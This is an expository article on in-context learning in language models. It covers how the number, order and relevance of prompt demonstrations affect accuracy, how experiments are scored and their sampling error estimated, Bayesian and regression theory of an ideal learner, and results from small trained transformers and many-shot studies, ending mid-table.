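# How the number, order and relevance of examples in a prompt affect in-context learning, and where it fails on hard tasks

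## In-context learning and how its experiments are measured

In-context learning (ICL) is the improvement a language model shows on a task when its prompt contains examples of that task. The model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, don't change. For example, someone who wants to sort customer messages by topic can give the model a few messages labeled with their correct topics, followed by a new message for it to label. Researchers call each example a demonstration, or a shot. A zero-shot prompt has no demonstrations, a few-shot prompt has a handful, and a many-shot prompt has dozens to thousands.

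A language model is a program that continues text. It cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The prompt is the text the model starts from. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can take in at once, so it limits how many demonstrations a prompt can hold.

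Before 2020, people who wanted a language model to do a particular task usually fine-tuned it, changing its weights by training it further on thousands or more labelled examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tried to avoid that step by testing OpenAI's GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, using prompts alone. Their few-shot prompts held as many demonstrations as would fit in a window of 2,048 tokens, typically 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with only an instruction, 68.0% with one demonstration and 71.2% with a few-shot prompt. The few-shot score was higher than those of fine-tuned models that also had to answer without looking anything up. On Natural Questions, another question set, GPT-3 reached 29.9%, compared with 4% for an earlier attempt at the same idea. *A Survey of Large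 Language Models* (2023) later described in-context learning as a typical way of using such models.

Early gains from demonstrations were uneven. On LAMBADA, where the model must supply the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 76.2% with no demonstrations, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several. The zero-shot prompt also had a different layout, so the first two scores are not directly comparable. Brown and colleagues thought the model needed several demonstrations to infer that the answer is always exactly one word. Learning this answer format can raise a model's score without improving its understanding of passages. They also left open whether GPT-3 learns a new task from its prompt or recognises one it met in training. Because more demonstrations were "usually but not always better", they tried several counts on separate practice questions where they could and used the best one on the test.

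Context windows have since grown from 2,048 tokens in GPT-3 to 128,000 in models such as GPT-4o, which made many-shot prompts possible (*Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching*, 2025). Agarwal and colleagues ran the first large study of these prompts in 2024.

### A prompt for sorting bank messages

Many of these experiments use the BANKING77 dataset. *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders* (Casanueva, Temčinas and colleagues, 2020) introduced it, with 13,083 messages from bank customers, each labelled with one of 77 topics. Some topics are similar. For example, a failed top-up never went through, while a reverted top-up seemed to go through before the money disappeared again. Single words can also be misleading, since a message from a customer who has found a lost card and wants to use it again belongs under "link to existing card".

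Here is a three-shot prompt for the task, with invented messages:

```
message: My top-up was refused twice this morning.
topic: failed top-up

message: I think I left my card on the train.
topic: card lost

message: Yesterday's top-up was in my balance and now it isn't.
topic: reverted top-up

message: I tried to add 50 pounds but it wouldn't go through.
topic:
```

The last message is the target item, the question that the model must answer. The prompt breaks off after "topic:", and the likeliest continuation, if all goes well, is "failed top-up". Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, write this arrangement as

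y′ = LLM(x′ | (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ))

where x′ is the target item, y′ is the model's answer, and each pair (xᵢ, yᵢ) is a demonstration's input with its correct answer. The vertical bar means "given". In the bank prompt n is 3.

For mathematics, a bare answer shows little about how to reach it, so experimenters often add a chain of thought, meaning the intermediate reasoning steps written out before the answer. With Cᵢ for the worked solution in demonstration i, the notation becomes

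(C′, y′) = LLM(x′ | (x₁, C₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, Cₙ, yₙ))

and the model now produces its own reasoning C′ as well as an answer. A reasoning model, one trained to produce a long chain of thought before answering, does this even when the prompt has no worked solutions in it.

### What experimenters change

The simplest variable to change is n, the number of demonstrations. An experimenter can extend the bank prompt from three demonstrations to thirty or three thousand and plot accuracy against n.

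The order of the demonstrations is a separate variable, because the list in the formula is a sequence. Three demonstrations have six possible orders and ten have more than 3.6 million, so experimenters try only a sample. Order sensitivity is how much accuracy varies across these orders. Chung and colleagues measure it by shuffling one set of demonstrations five times and taking the standard deviation of the five accuracies. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, instead count how many of the model's answers change after a shuffle. The two measures can give different results. For example, if a shuffle turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, twenty answers have changed but accuracy has stayed the same.

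Experimenters can also keep n fixed and change the demonstrations. They may draw them at random or use retrieval, which picks demonstrations for each target item by their similarity to it. For the target message above, retrieval would probably fill the prompt with other messages about top-ups. A careless swap changes the order as well as the content, so *Order Matters* (2025) keeps to a default order (for sorting tasks, alphabetical by label and then by text) whenever the demonstrations change. Brown and colleagues drew a new random set for every test question, whereas many-shot researchers tend to draw one set and reuse it for all of them, which means an unlucky draw can worsen every answer in the run.

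An experiment can also include the target item among the demonstrations, with its correct answer. This would invalidate an ordinary test, but it is a useful check of whether a model can make full use of its context. A model that can should find the matching message and copy its topic, so any error shows that it failed to do so. A high score is evidence of successful lookup, but it doesn't show that the model could sort a message without being given the answer.

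### Scores

Most of these experiments report exact-match accuracy, the share of test questions on which the model's answer matches the reference answer. Models tend to surround an answer with other text, so the scoring program must extract it first. Chung and colleagues, for instance, extract the final number or expression from the output and compare only that. There is no partial credit, so a geometry solution with nine correct steps and an error in the tenth scores zero, while a lucky guess scores one. Blind guessing gets 25% on questions with four options, about 1.3% when the answer is one of 77 equally common bank topics, and almost nothing on a competition problem whose answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999.

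Exact match works badly for translation, where a sentence usually has many acceptable versions. Researchers there often use chrF++, which measures overlap with a reference translation. Its older form, chrF, compares runs of up to six characters. Precision P is the percentage of the output's runs that also occur in the reference, and recall R is the percentage of the reference's runs that also occur in the output. *Anticipation-Free Training for Simultaneous Machine Translation* (2022) gives the formula that combines them:

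chrF = (1 + β²) · P · R / (β² · P + R), usually with β = 2

Setting β to 2 gives recall more weight than precision. An output with 60% precision and 40% recall scores about 43, and one with 40% precision and 60% recall scores about 55, so leaving material out lowers the score more than adding some. Popović (2017), in *CHRF++*, extended the score to count matches of single words and word pairs as well as character runs. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024) prefers this version to chrF because it takes word order into account. A chrF++ score of 40 does not mean that 40% of the sentences are right, so it cannot be compared with an accuracy of 40%.

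### Why a longer prompt changes several things at once

If accuracy on the bank messages rises when the prompt grows from 10 demonstrations to 100, the model may have learned the task better. But the longer prompt also differs in other ways, and any of them could have raised the score.

One benefit of adding demonstrations is that the prompt covers more of the possible labels. If all 77 topics were equally common, the chance that n random demonstrations include the target item's topic would be 1 − (76/77)ⁿ, which is 12% for 10 demonstrations, 73% for 100 and 96% for 250. A model that has never seen the label "reverted top-up" has to guess the bank's name for that topic, and a sensible paraphrase counts as wrong under exact match. Bertsch and colleagues gave two of the strongest models of 2024 between 50 and 3,000 demonstrations from a similar dataset with 151 topics, and the number of invalid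 labels kept falling after accuracy had levelled off. In most of their experiments, they remove this advantage by forcing the model to choose from the list of valid labels.

They also tested coverage more directly by deleting half the topics from a dataset and measuring how many demonstrations the model needed to reach 95% of its maximum accuracy. With an 80,000-token version of Llama 2 and the bank messages, that number fell from 43% to 29% of the demonstrations that fit in the context window, which coverage would explain. But for a set of questions sorted into 50 types, it rose from 25% to 32%, so coverage is part of the explanation but can't be all of it.

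A larger random set of examples is also more likely to contain a close match for the target item, so relevance rises with the number of examples even when nobody selects for it.

Adding demonstrations also lengthens the prompt, by an amount that depends on the task. Bertsch and colleagues count about 27 tokens per bank demonstration, including formatting, so a thousand take up some 27,000 tokens. Chung and colleagues estimate that a geometry demonstration, which includes a worked solution, can be up to 30 times as long. They stop at 128 of these because that many already take up roughly 100,000 tokens. A hundred-shot prompt can therefore be a few pages long or the length of a small book. Better coverage can raise the score, but the added length can lower it because some models make poor use of material in the middle of a long prompt. A flat curve might mean that extra demonstrations do nothing,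 or that they help and the added length cancels the benefit.

An experimenter can separate these causes by keeping one constant, for example by including every topic in every prompt, or by adding irrelevant text to the short prompts until they are as long as the long ones. A simple plot of accuracy against n controls for neither topic coverage nor prompt length.

### Sampling noise

Even a perfectly designed comparison rests on a limited number of test questions, and a different batch would have given a different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool. If the model's accuracy over the whole pool is p, each question contributes a 1 or a 0 with variance p(1 − p), and averaging over N independent questions divides that variance by N. The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured accuracy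 and the true one:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / N)

Three tests of very different sizes illustrate this. According to *SOD* (2026), the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition, has 30 problems a year, and GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice science questions written by experts with doctorates. The geometry part of MATH, a collection of mathematics problems, has 479 test questions, according to *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2026).

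| Test | Questions | Accuracy | Standard error | Gap needed between two independent scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, one year | 30 | 50% | 9.1 points | 25 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 60% | 3.5 points | 9.7 points |
| MATH geometry | 479 | 70% | 2.1 points | 5.8 points |

The last column gives the smallest difference between two prompts' scores that would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level if each prompt were tested on a separate set of questions. It is the standard error multiplied by 1.96 and by √2, because both scores are noisy. On one year's AIME, a prompt that raises the number of problems solved from 15 to 18 improves the score by ten percentage points, but this is weak evidence that the prompt is better.

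Experimenters can test both prompts on the same questions and compare the results question by question. A hard question tends to be hard under either prompt, so this comparison cancels much of the luck in the choice of questions. In an invented example on GPQA Diamond, prompts A and B are both right or both wrong on 179 of the 198 questions, B alone is right on 15, and A alone is right on 4. B leads by 5.6 points. If the two scores are treated as independent, the standard error of that lead is 4.9 points, almost as large as the lead itself. Miller's paired formula, which uses the differences on individual questions, gives a standard error of 2.2 points, which suggests that the lead is not due to chance.

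Pairing doesn't always help that much, partly because a model can answer the same question differently each time it runs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this prediction noise from the data noise that comes from the choice of questions. On a programming test with 164 problems and accuracy near 50%, two models had to differ by 11 points to be told apart when their scores were treated as independent, and by 8 when paired. Pairing them and also averaging over repeated answers reduced the required difference to between 2 and 4 points. The same arithmetic applies to two prompts given to one model. However, running the same 30 problems a hundred times gives a precise score for only those problems and doesn't reduce the data noise.

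The simple formula is also unreliable on small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions and found that the formula's error bars were too narrow. At 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. The formula fails at the extremes, giving a standard error of zero to a model that solves all 30 problems on a test. Bowyer and colleagues recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which runs from about 89% to 100% for a score of 30 out of 30.

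When applied to a single prompt, none of these formulas accounts for the variation due to which demonstrations the prompt happens to contain. Bertsch and colleagues address this by averaging over ten random shuffles of the training data, which vary both the demonstrations and their order. However, they use the same 250 test questions for all ten shuffles, so averaging doesn't remove the data noise. Prediction noise similarly complicates measuring order sensitivity, because if a model's answers vary from run to run, its accuracy will differ somewhat across five orders even when order has no effect.

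## Theory and small trained models: what an ideal learner would gain

It is hard to judge how well a model uses its demonstrations without knowing how much it could have gained from them. For simple artificial tasks, researchers can use probability theory to calculate how much each demonstration would improve the predictions of an ideal learner, one that draws every justified conclusion from its prompt and no unjustified ones. They have compared language models with this ideal, and have also trained small models from scratch on similar tasks.

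### Demonstrations as evidence about the task

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) argue in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that in-context learning comes from a skill models learn by predicting text, which is working out what pattern a document follows. Documents tend to keep to one pattern, and a model has to identify it to predict the next word well. A short biography, for instance, usually gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. If a prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then breaks off after "Marie Curie was", the model infers that the lines pair names with nationalities and continues with "Polish".

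For a list of possible tasks, the account comes down to one formula:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | task, prompt) · p(task | prompt)

The sum is over every task the model could infer. Demonstrations affect the sum mainly through the last factor, the probability of each task given the prompt.

Suppose that the task the user has in mind has a probability of 1% before any demonstrations, and that each demonstration is three times as probable under that task as under the alternatives. The odds start at 1 to 99, and by Bayes' rule each demonstration multiplies them by 3. After four demonstrations, the odds are 81 to 99, a probability of 45%. After five, they are 243 to 99, or 71%. The first demonstration adds about two percentage points and the tenth less than half a point, so most of the gain comes in between. A task with an initial probability of 1 in 10,000 needs nine demonstrations to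 pass 50%.

In this account, the model recognises a task that its training already covered, one of the two possibilities Brown and colleagues left open for GPT-3. That would explain how a few demonstrations can help so much.

The ideal learner also reaches the same conclusion whatever the order of the demonstrations, because multiplying the same numbers in a different order gives the same product. This holds as long as the demonstrations are independent of each other once the task is fixed. An exact copy of an earlier demonstration, for example, isn't independent, so it doesn't multiply the odds by 3 again. A demonstration that is equally probable under every candidate task multiplies the odds by 1, which leaves them unchanged. One that favours the wrong tasks by 3 to 1 cancels one that favours the right task by 3 to 1.

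Real prompts break the independence condition slightly, even for a perfect predictor of text. A model trained on documents treats the whole prompt as one document, and in a biography "Mahatma Gandhi" almost never comes straight after "German". Each demonstration's probability therefore depends a little on what precedes it. Xie and colleagues show that separators such as line breaks limit the problem. The probability of the whole prompt is roughly the product of the demonstrations' separate probabilities, with a bounded error for each one. They then prove that the model's predictions become as good as possible, given enough demonstrations, if each demonstration reveals more about the task than these errors obscure. For every wrong task θ, the condition is

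Σⱼ KLⱼ(θ*‖θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

where θ* is the right task. Each KL term measures how differently the two tasks predict the j-th token of a demonstration, and the ε terms bound the errors at the start of a demonstration and at the separator. A longer demonstration has more terms in its sum, so length can help as well as number.

The proof assumes that the model exactly matches the statistics of its training text and that the user's task is among those it could infer. To see what happens in practice, Xie and colleagues trained small models on GINC, a small artificial dataset they generated. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the demonstrations, as the theory suggests. But it also changed with their order, as it does in large models, and in some settings a prompt with no demonstrations did better than one with a few. The theorem, which concerns the limit of many demonstrations, doesn't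 predict the size of either effect.

### Why more unknowns require more demonstrations

Picking a task from a list can take only a few demonstrations. Estimating unknown quantities usually takes more. The standard example is linear regression, in which each answer is a weighted sum of the inputs plus some noise:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + noise

The d coefficients, w₁ to w_d, stay the same throughout the prompt, and the learner has to estimate them from the demonstrations. Suppose that the inputs are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, that the noise has variance 1, and that the learner knows almost nothing about the coefficients beforehand. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, use a classical result for this case. After n demonstrations, the ideal learner's average squared error on a target item, leaving out the noise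 in that item's own answer, is

error = d / (n − d − 1), for n of at least d + 2

The uncertainty that remains in each direction averages 1/(n − d − 1), so the total error across all d directions averages d/(n − d − 1). If the inputs covered every direction evenly, the error would be d/n. Random inputs cover some directions thinly, so matching that error takes d + 1 more demonstrations.

| Demonstrations | Error with 5 unknowns | Error with 20 unknowns |
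|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.25 | no finite average |
| 25 | 0.26 | 5.00 |
| 50 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 200 | 0.03 | 0.11 |

The learner needs 56 demonstrations to bring the error down to 0.1 with 5 unknowns, and 221 with 20 unknowns. With 20 unknowns and fewer than 22 demonstrations, the formula gives no finite error, though a learner with some prior idea of the coefficients would still have finite error.

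The order of the demonstrations doesn't matter here either, because the ideal learner needs only the totals of the products xᵢxⱼ and xᵢy, which are the same in any order. Relevance is less simple than in the first example. A demonstration in which x₁ is zero contains no direct information about w₁, but it can still help. If one demonstration shows that w₁ + w₂ is about 5 and another, with x₁ at zero, shows that w₂ is about 3, the learner can conclude that w₁ is about 2. The demonstration most similar to the target item is therefore not always the most useful one to add.

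The formula covers only one kind of difficulty, the number of things the learner has to find out. It assumes the learner does all the arithmetic perfectly. A geometry problem can be hard even when the task is clear, and demonstrations may then have little left to reveal about the task.

### What a task description is worth

Many prompts describe the task in words, with or without demonstrations. Nguyen and colleagues measure a description's value as the number of extra demonstrations that would lower the error by the same amount. In their regression model, a description gives an estimate of each coefficient with standard deviation τ, and its precision is c = 1/τ². A learner with only the description has a squared error of τ² per coefficient, or d/c across all d coefficients. This equals d/(n − d − 1), the error from n demonstrations alone, when n = c + d + 1.

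For five coefficients, each known to within about 0.1, c is 100 and the description is worth 106 demonstrations. Its value falls slightly as real demonstrations accumulate, to 103 after the first hundred. The value of a partial description can rise instead. A description that gives three of the five coefficients just as precisely is worth only 3.2 demonstrations at first, because the other two coefficients cause nearly all the error. It is worth 44 after 100 demonstrations have narrowed down those two.

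A description can be worth much less if it might concern the wrong task. Let p be the probability that it concerns the right one. With no demonstrations to check the description against, the ideal learner multiplies its estimates by p. The remaining error is at least 1 − p² of the error without a description, however precise the description is. When the learner knows little else about the d coefficients, the description is therefore worth at most about p²d demonstrations. At p = 0.9, that is about 4 demonstrations for five coefficients and 16 for twenty. In Nguyen and colleagues' simulations, where the learner knows slightly more at the start, a 10% risk of irrelevance reduces the worth of the five-coefficient description from 106 demonstrations to 4.7. After 100 demonstrations, which the learner can use to check whether the description is relevant, the description is worth another 83.5 demonstrations.

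### How language models compare with the ideal

To test language models, Nguyen and colleagues used a simpler task with one unknown. The prompt lists numbers scattered around an unknown mean with a standard deviation of 60, and asks for the next number. A description adds an estimate of the mean and states how precise it is. If the estimate has a standard deviation of 10, it is as precise as (60/10)² = 36 demonstrations. With a description pointing to m and n demonstrations averaging ȳ, the ideal answer is

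(36m + nȳ) / (36 + n)

All the inputs are the same in this task, so the extra d + 1 doesn't arise and the description should be worth about 36. The ideal learner's measured worth on the 200 test tasks was 34.6. In the table below, the worth is the median over prompts with one, two and four demonstrations. The last three columns give the root-mean-square error, roughly the typical distance between the answer and the true mean.

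| Predictor | Reasoning | Description's worth | Error, 1 demonstration | Error, 2 | Error, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal learner | – | 34.6 | 9.5 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | off | 10 | 15.2 | 16.3 | 18.4 |
| GPT-6 Sol | on | 35 | 9.5 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | off | 5.8 | 13.6 | 18.9 | 18.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | on | 35 | 9.5 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | off | 2.0 | 32.6 | 39.1 | 24.0 |
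| Gemma 4 31B | on | 35 | 9.5 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | off | 5.5 | 28.5 | 33.6 | 26.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | on | undefined | 9.6 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | off | 2.7 | 31.5 | 30.5 | 23.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | on | undefined | 11.9 | 32.2 | 11.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | on | 28 | 27.0 | 9.3 | 10.1 |

Without reasoning, every model got less than a third of the ideal value from the description. With reasoning, four of the six models were within 0.3 of the ideal error throughout. For three models, the runs with and without reasoning also differed in other ways, such as the serving software, but Claude Opus 4.6's runs differed only in the reasoning setting and showed the same gap.

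Several models did worse with more demonstrations, which should not happen to an ideal learner on average. GPT-6 Sol's error without reasoning rose from 15.2 with one demonstration to 18.4 with four. This seems to be mainly because models give the demonstrations too much weight. The average of four demonstrations is typically off by 30, while the description is off by 10, so the ideal learner still gives the description 90% of the weight. In a larger run of 2,000 tasks without reasoning, Gemma 4 31B's weight on the description fell from 72% with one demonstration to 18% with four.

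The jump to 32.2 for gpt-oss-20b probably has a different cause. About 2% of its answers with reasoning were more than 40 away from the ideal answer, often because of an arithmetic mistake, and squaring the errors makes such answers count heavily. A single answer that is wrong by 430 would raise the error over 200 tasks from 9.5 to about 32. The same model also got worse with long lists when it had no description. Its error rose from 19.0 with 32 demonstrations to 24.7 with 64, while the ideal error fell from 10.0 to 7.4. With 64 numbers to average, 62 of its 200 answers were more than 20 away from the correct average. The extra demonstrations made the calculation longer, and the added mistakes outweighed the benefit of more evidence.

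The worth column also needs careful reading, because it compares each model with its own performance without a description. Two entries are undefined because, for most of the prompts, no number of demonstrations up to 64 brought the model's error as low as the description did. A description can also look valuable because the model learns poorly from demonstrations. Nguyen and colleagues found this in a second task, where a company files messages in one of two folders by one of 60 possible rules. A note narrows the 60 rules down to two. With two sorted messages already in the prompt, the note was worth 11.4 more sorted messages to the ideal learner and 13.5 to GPT-6 Sol without reasoning. But GPT-6 Sol's error with the note was nearly five times the ideal learner's. The note was worth more to GPT-6 Sol because it learned so slowly from sorted messages that it needed many of them to match the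 note. With reasoning, the note was worth 9.5 to GPT-6 Sol and 9.9 to Claude Haiku 5.5.

They also returned to the number task and warned the models of a 10% chance that the description was wrong. The description was then worth 5.0 demonstrations to the ideal learner, and almost all of that came from noticing when the demonstrations contradicted it. With reasoning, the description was worth 5.0 demonstrations to Claude Opus 4.6, 4.8 to GPT-6 Sol and 3.2 to Claude Haiku 5.5. Without reasoning, it was worth only about 1 to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol.

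Most of these prompts state the statistics explicitly, which ordinary instructions rarely do. When Nguyen and colleagues wrote the estimate as "Mean: 510 ± 30", Claude Haiku 5.5 repeated the stated mean in 91% of the answers it gave after reasoning. This is not clearly a mistake, since the prompt no longer explains what the range means, but it shows that near-ideal results with explicit probabilities may not carry over to looser wording.

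### Small transformers trained from scratch

Current language models are transformers, networks in which each position in the text can draw on information from earlier positions. Training a small transformer on a single kind of task lets experimenters control everything it sees before the test. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) did this for linear regression with 20 coefficients and no noise. The network had 9.5 million weights and was trained on 32 million random sets of coefficients. Error was scaled so that answering zero every time would give an error of 1. Twenty demonstrations are just enough to determine all the coefficients, so an ideal learner would have zero error with 20 or more. The network's error was 0.02 with 20 demonstrations and 0.0006 with 40.

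The network can't have done this by looking up coefficients from training, because even the closest of the 32 million sets of coefficients would have given an error of about 0.2. When Garg and colleagues restricted training to 10,000 sets, the closest would have given an error of about 0.5, but the network did nearly as well as before.

The network also used relevant and irrelevant demonstrations in a close to ideal way. Ten demonstrations normally leave an error of about 0.5 because they determine only half of the 20 unknowns, but the error was 0.001 when the target item's input matched one of the ten. When the input was at right angles to all the demonstrations, they held no information about it, and the network's answers were close to zero, the best available guess.

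Knowing more about the type of task reduces the number of demonstrations needed. Garg and colleagues trained another network on regressions in which only 3 of the 20 coefficients were nonzero, and its error after ten demonstrations was 0.09 rather than 0.5. A third network learned decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no tests. After 100 demonstrations its error was 0.12, compared with 0.62 for XGBoost, a widely used program for fitting trees. XGBoost's error was 0.31 when it received the inputs in a more convenient form.

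The results were worse when test prompts differed from the training prompts. Tripling the size of the inputs raised the first network's error with 40 demonstrations from 0.0006 to 0.58. Adding noise to the answers made the error rise as the number of demonstrations approached 20 and fall again afterwards. Ordinary least squares, the usual method of fitting a line to data, has the same peak in error because it fits the noise when there are about as many data points as unknowns. An ideal learner that accounted for noise would avoid this peak, but the network had trained only on noiseless answers.

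Nguyen and colleagues found a similar dependence on training in networks of the same size trained on noisy regression with descriptions. Before any demonstrations, the value of a description to most networks was within 0.3 demonstrations of the ideal, and the largest gap was 14.3 against 16.1. But networks trained with 10% irrelevant descriptions still discounted descriptions by about that much when every one was relevant, and got only 60% of the possible benefit. When 10% of the test descriptions were irrelevant, networks trained with only relevant ones did worse with a description than without one from six demonstrations onward.

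### Recognising a task or working it out

The number of different tasks in training can determine whether a network recognises those tasks or learns a method that works on new ones. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on ten-state Markov chains, random processes that move between states with fixed probabilities. The networks had to predict the next state from the sequence so far.

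With fewer than about 94 chains in training, the network learned to identify which of them had produced a sequence, and it failed on new chains. With more, it learned to estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself, using a circuit that looks up what followed earlier occurrences of the current state. Between about 94 and 7,000 chains, this general method was temporary, and with enough further training the network switched to identifying training chains. Gibson and colleagues expect the general method to last above 7,000 chains, a threshold they estimated by extrapolation. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) also describes in-context learning that disappears after long training.

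Identifying a familiar chain takes a shorter sequence than estimating a new one. This matches the two calculations above, where choosing among known tasks took a handful of demonstrations and estimating 20 coefficients took hundreds. To confirm that the network had formed an internal summary of the task, Gibson and colleagues copied that summary from the network's processing of a sequence from one chain into its processing of a sequence from another. The network then predicted according to the first chain.

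Researchers had disagreed about why networks change from one method to the other. Nguyen and Nallamala (2025), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, attributed the change to the speeds at which a network learns the two methods. Another explanation was that networks generalise when they lack the capacity to memorise more. Gibson and colleagues found evidence for both. Speed determines the lower threshold, because whichever method develops first suppresses the other. Limited capacity probably determines the upper threshold.

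### Demonstrations of the wrong task

An ideal learner can ignore irrelevant demonstrations only if it can tell that they are irrelevant. In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on linear and quadratic functions of two inputs, with only one function per prompt. The test prompts began with up to 20 linear demonstrations, followed by some quadratic ones and then a quadratic target item.

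Without the linear demonstrations, three or more quadratic ones brought the error almost to zero. Each linear demonstration raised the error, and each further quadratic one lowered it again, but by less each time. The exception was the network that recovered best, where a few linear demonstrations reduced the error when there were very few quadratic ones. Rød and colleagues suspect that the linear demonstrations steered this network towards smaller coefficients, which are a safer guess when there is little evidence.

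Recovery also depended on the order of training. Networks that trained first on linear and then on quadratic functions recovered fastest, but they had become noticeably worse at linear functions. Those that trained on a random mixture throughout recovered least. When Rød and colleagues reversed the test, with quadratic demonstrations first and a linear target, the early demonstrations interfered in the same way.

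These errors are partly reasonable, because no training prompt switched functions midway. Even an ideal learner with the same experience would have taken all the demonstrations as evidence about one function. The misleading demonstrations also always came first, so the design can't separate the effect of their presence from the effect of their position.

### What small models cannot show about large ones

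Garg and colleagues leave open how far large language models use learning methods like those their own networks acquired. They trained and tested their networks on the same family of tasks, so the networks never had to infer what kind of task a prompt contained. A language model trains on text on many subjects and has to infer the kind of task first. Rød and colleagues likewise warn against treating their results as measurements of large models.

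Specific numbers are even less likely to carry over. The thresholds of 94 and 7,000 tasks come from a two-layer network and ten-state chains. Gibson and colleagues roughly doubled the lower threshold by slowing the training of one circuit, and raised it tenfold by giving the network the identity of each chain. Nobody has a comparable count of the distinct tasks in a language model's training text. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024), whose experiments Gibson and colleagues repeated and extended, concludes that in-context learning is a mixture of different algorithms, and that it may not be possible to make claims about it that hold in every setting.

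Small networks do show what the transformer design is capable of. The networks Nguyen and colleagues trained came close to the ideal on five unknowns without writing out any reasoning, after about 41 million training prompts for that task alone. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning off, fell well short of it on a task with only one unknown. General training on text evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will weigh its demonstrations as well as a much smaller network trained only to do that.

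## Adding more demonstrations

On average, an ideal learner improves with each extra demonstration, though usually by less each time. Nobody can calculate this ideal for real tasks, so researchers add demonstrations to the prompt and plot the score. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal, Singh and colleagues, 2024) did this for a wide range of tasks, with up to 8,192 demonstrations in a prompt. It used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model whose context window of a million tokens was then the largest available to the public.

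For each number of demonstrations, they drew several random sets and averaged the scores. Each longer prompt included all the demonstrations from the shorter ones. The table compares a few-shot prompt with the best many-shot prompt on ten of the tasks. The gains are in points of each task's own score, so not all rows are comparable.

| Task | Few-shot count | Best many-shot count | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
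| Running parity of 20 binary digits | 16 | 8,192 | 36.4 |
| Classifying lists of 64 numbers | 4 per class | 512 per class | 21.0 |
| Sentiment of financial news, with arbitrary labels | 32 | 2,048 | 18.2 |
| Translation from English to Bemba | 10 | 997 | 15.3 |
| Eight reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard | 3 | 50 | 10.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 5 | 125 | 9.2 |
| MATH | 4 | 125 | 7.9 |
| School word problems (GSM8K), with MATH demonstrations | 4 | 500 | 7.9 |
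| News summaries (XLSum) | 5 | 500 | 5.0 |
| Choosing the best of four programs | 4 | 128 | 5.0 |

"Many-Shot In-Context Learning" tested translation on Bemba and Kurdish because language models lagged furthest behind specialised systems on these languages. With one sentence pair in the prompt, Gemini scored 28.3 on Bemba and 39.5 on Kurdish. With 997 pairs, about 85,000 tokens, it scored 47.2 and 44.0. The best earlier systems had reached about 35 and 40. Fine-tuning the same model on the same 997 pairs gave 47.7 and 46.5, so prompting nearly matched fine-tuning on Bemba and fell 2.5 points short on Kurdish. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus also improved on Bemba with more pairs, but hardly at all on Kurdish.

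The planning task asks for a sequence of moves by trucks and aeroplanes that delivers packages to the right cities. As the number of demonstrations grew, the share of 600 problems solved by an April 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro rose steadily from 42% to 62%. On the same problems, the original February version improved quickly up to ten demonstrations and then levelled off.

The gains on GPQA and MATH are less certain. On GPQA Diamond, the 9.2-point gain is just short of the 9.7 points needed to tell two independent scores apart, although averaging over several draws and pairing the questions would make it more convincing. On MATH, the size of the gain depends heavily on which four-shot prompt is used for comparison. Another four-shot prompt, the Minerva prompt, scored 55.7%, and the many-shot scores that Agarwal and colleagues plot reach only about 60%, so many-shot prompting beat a good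 short prompt by much less than 7.9 points.

### Log-linear rise, plateau and decline

Researchers usually plot these scores on a logarithmic axis, where each doubling of n takes up the same width. A log-linear curve is a straight line on such a plot:

score = a + b · log₂ n

Here a is the score with one demonstration and b is the gain from each doubling. The Bemba scores fit this quite well. Between 1 and 250 pairs, about eight doublings, the score rose from 28.3 to 43.3, or 1.9 points per doubling. Between 250 and 997 pairs, two more doublings, it rose by 3.9 points, or almost the same amount per doubling. At that rate, going from 500 pairs to 1,000 adds only as much as going from one to two.

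Other curves flatten out or turn downwards. The table shows an invented example of each shape. The first curve is 50 + 3 log₂ n. The second is 80 − 30/(1 + n/20), which rises towards a limit of 80. The third gains three points per doubling, like the first, but loses 0.02 points for each demonstration because the prompt gets longer.

| Demonstrations | Log-linear | Plateau | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
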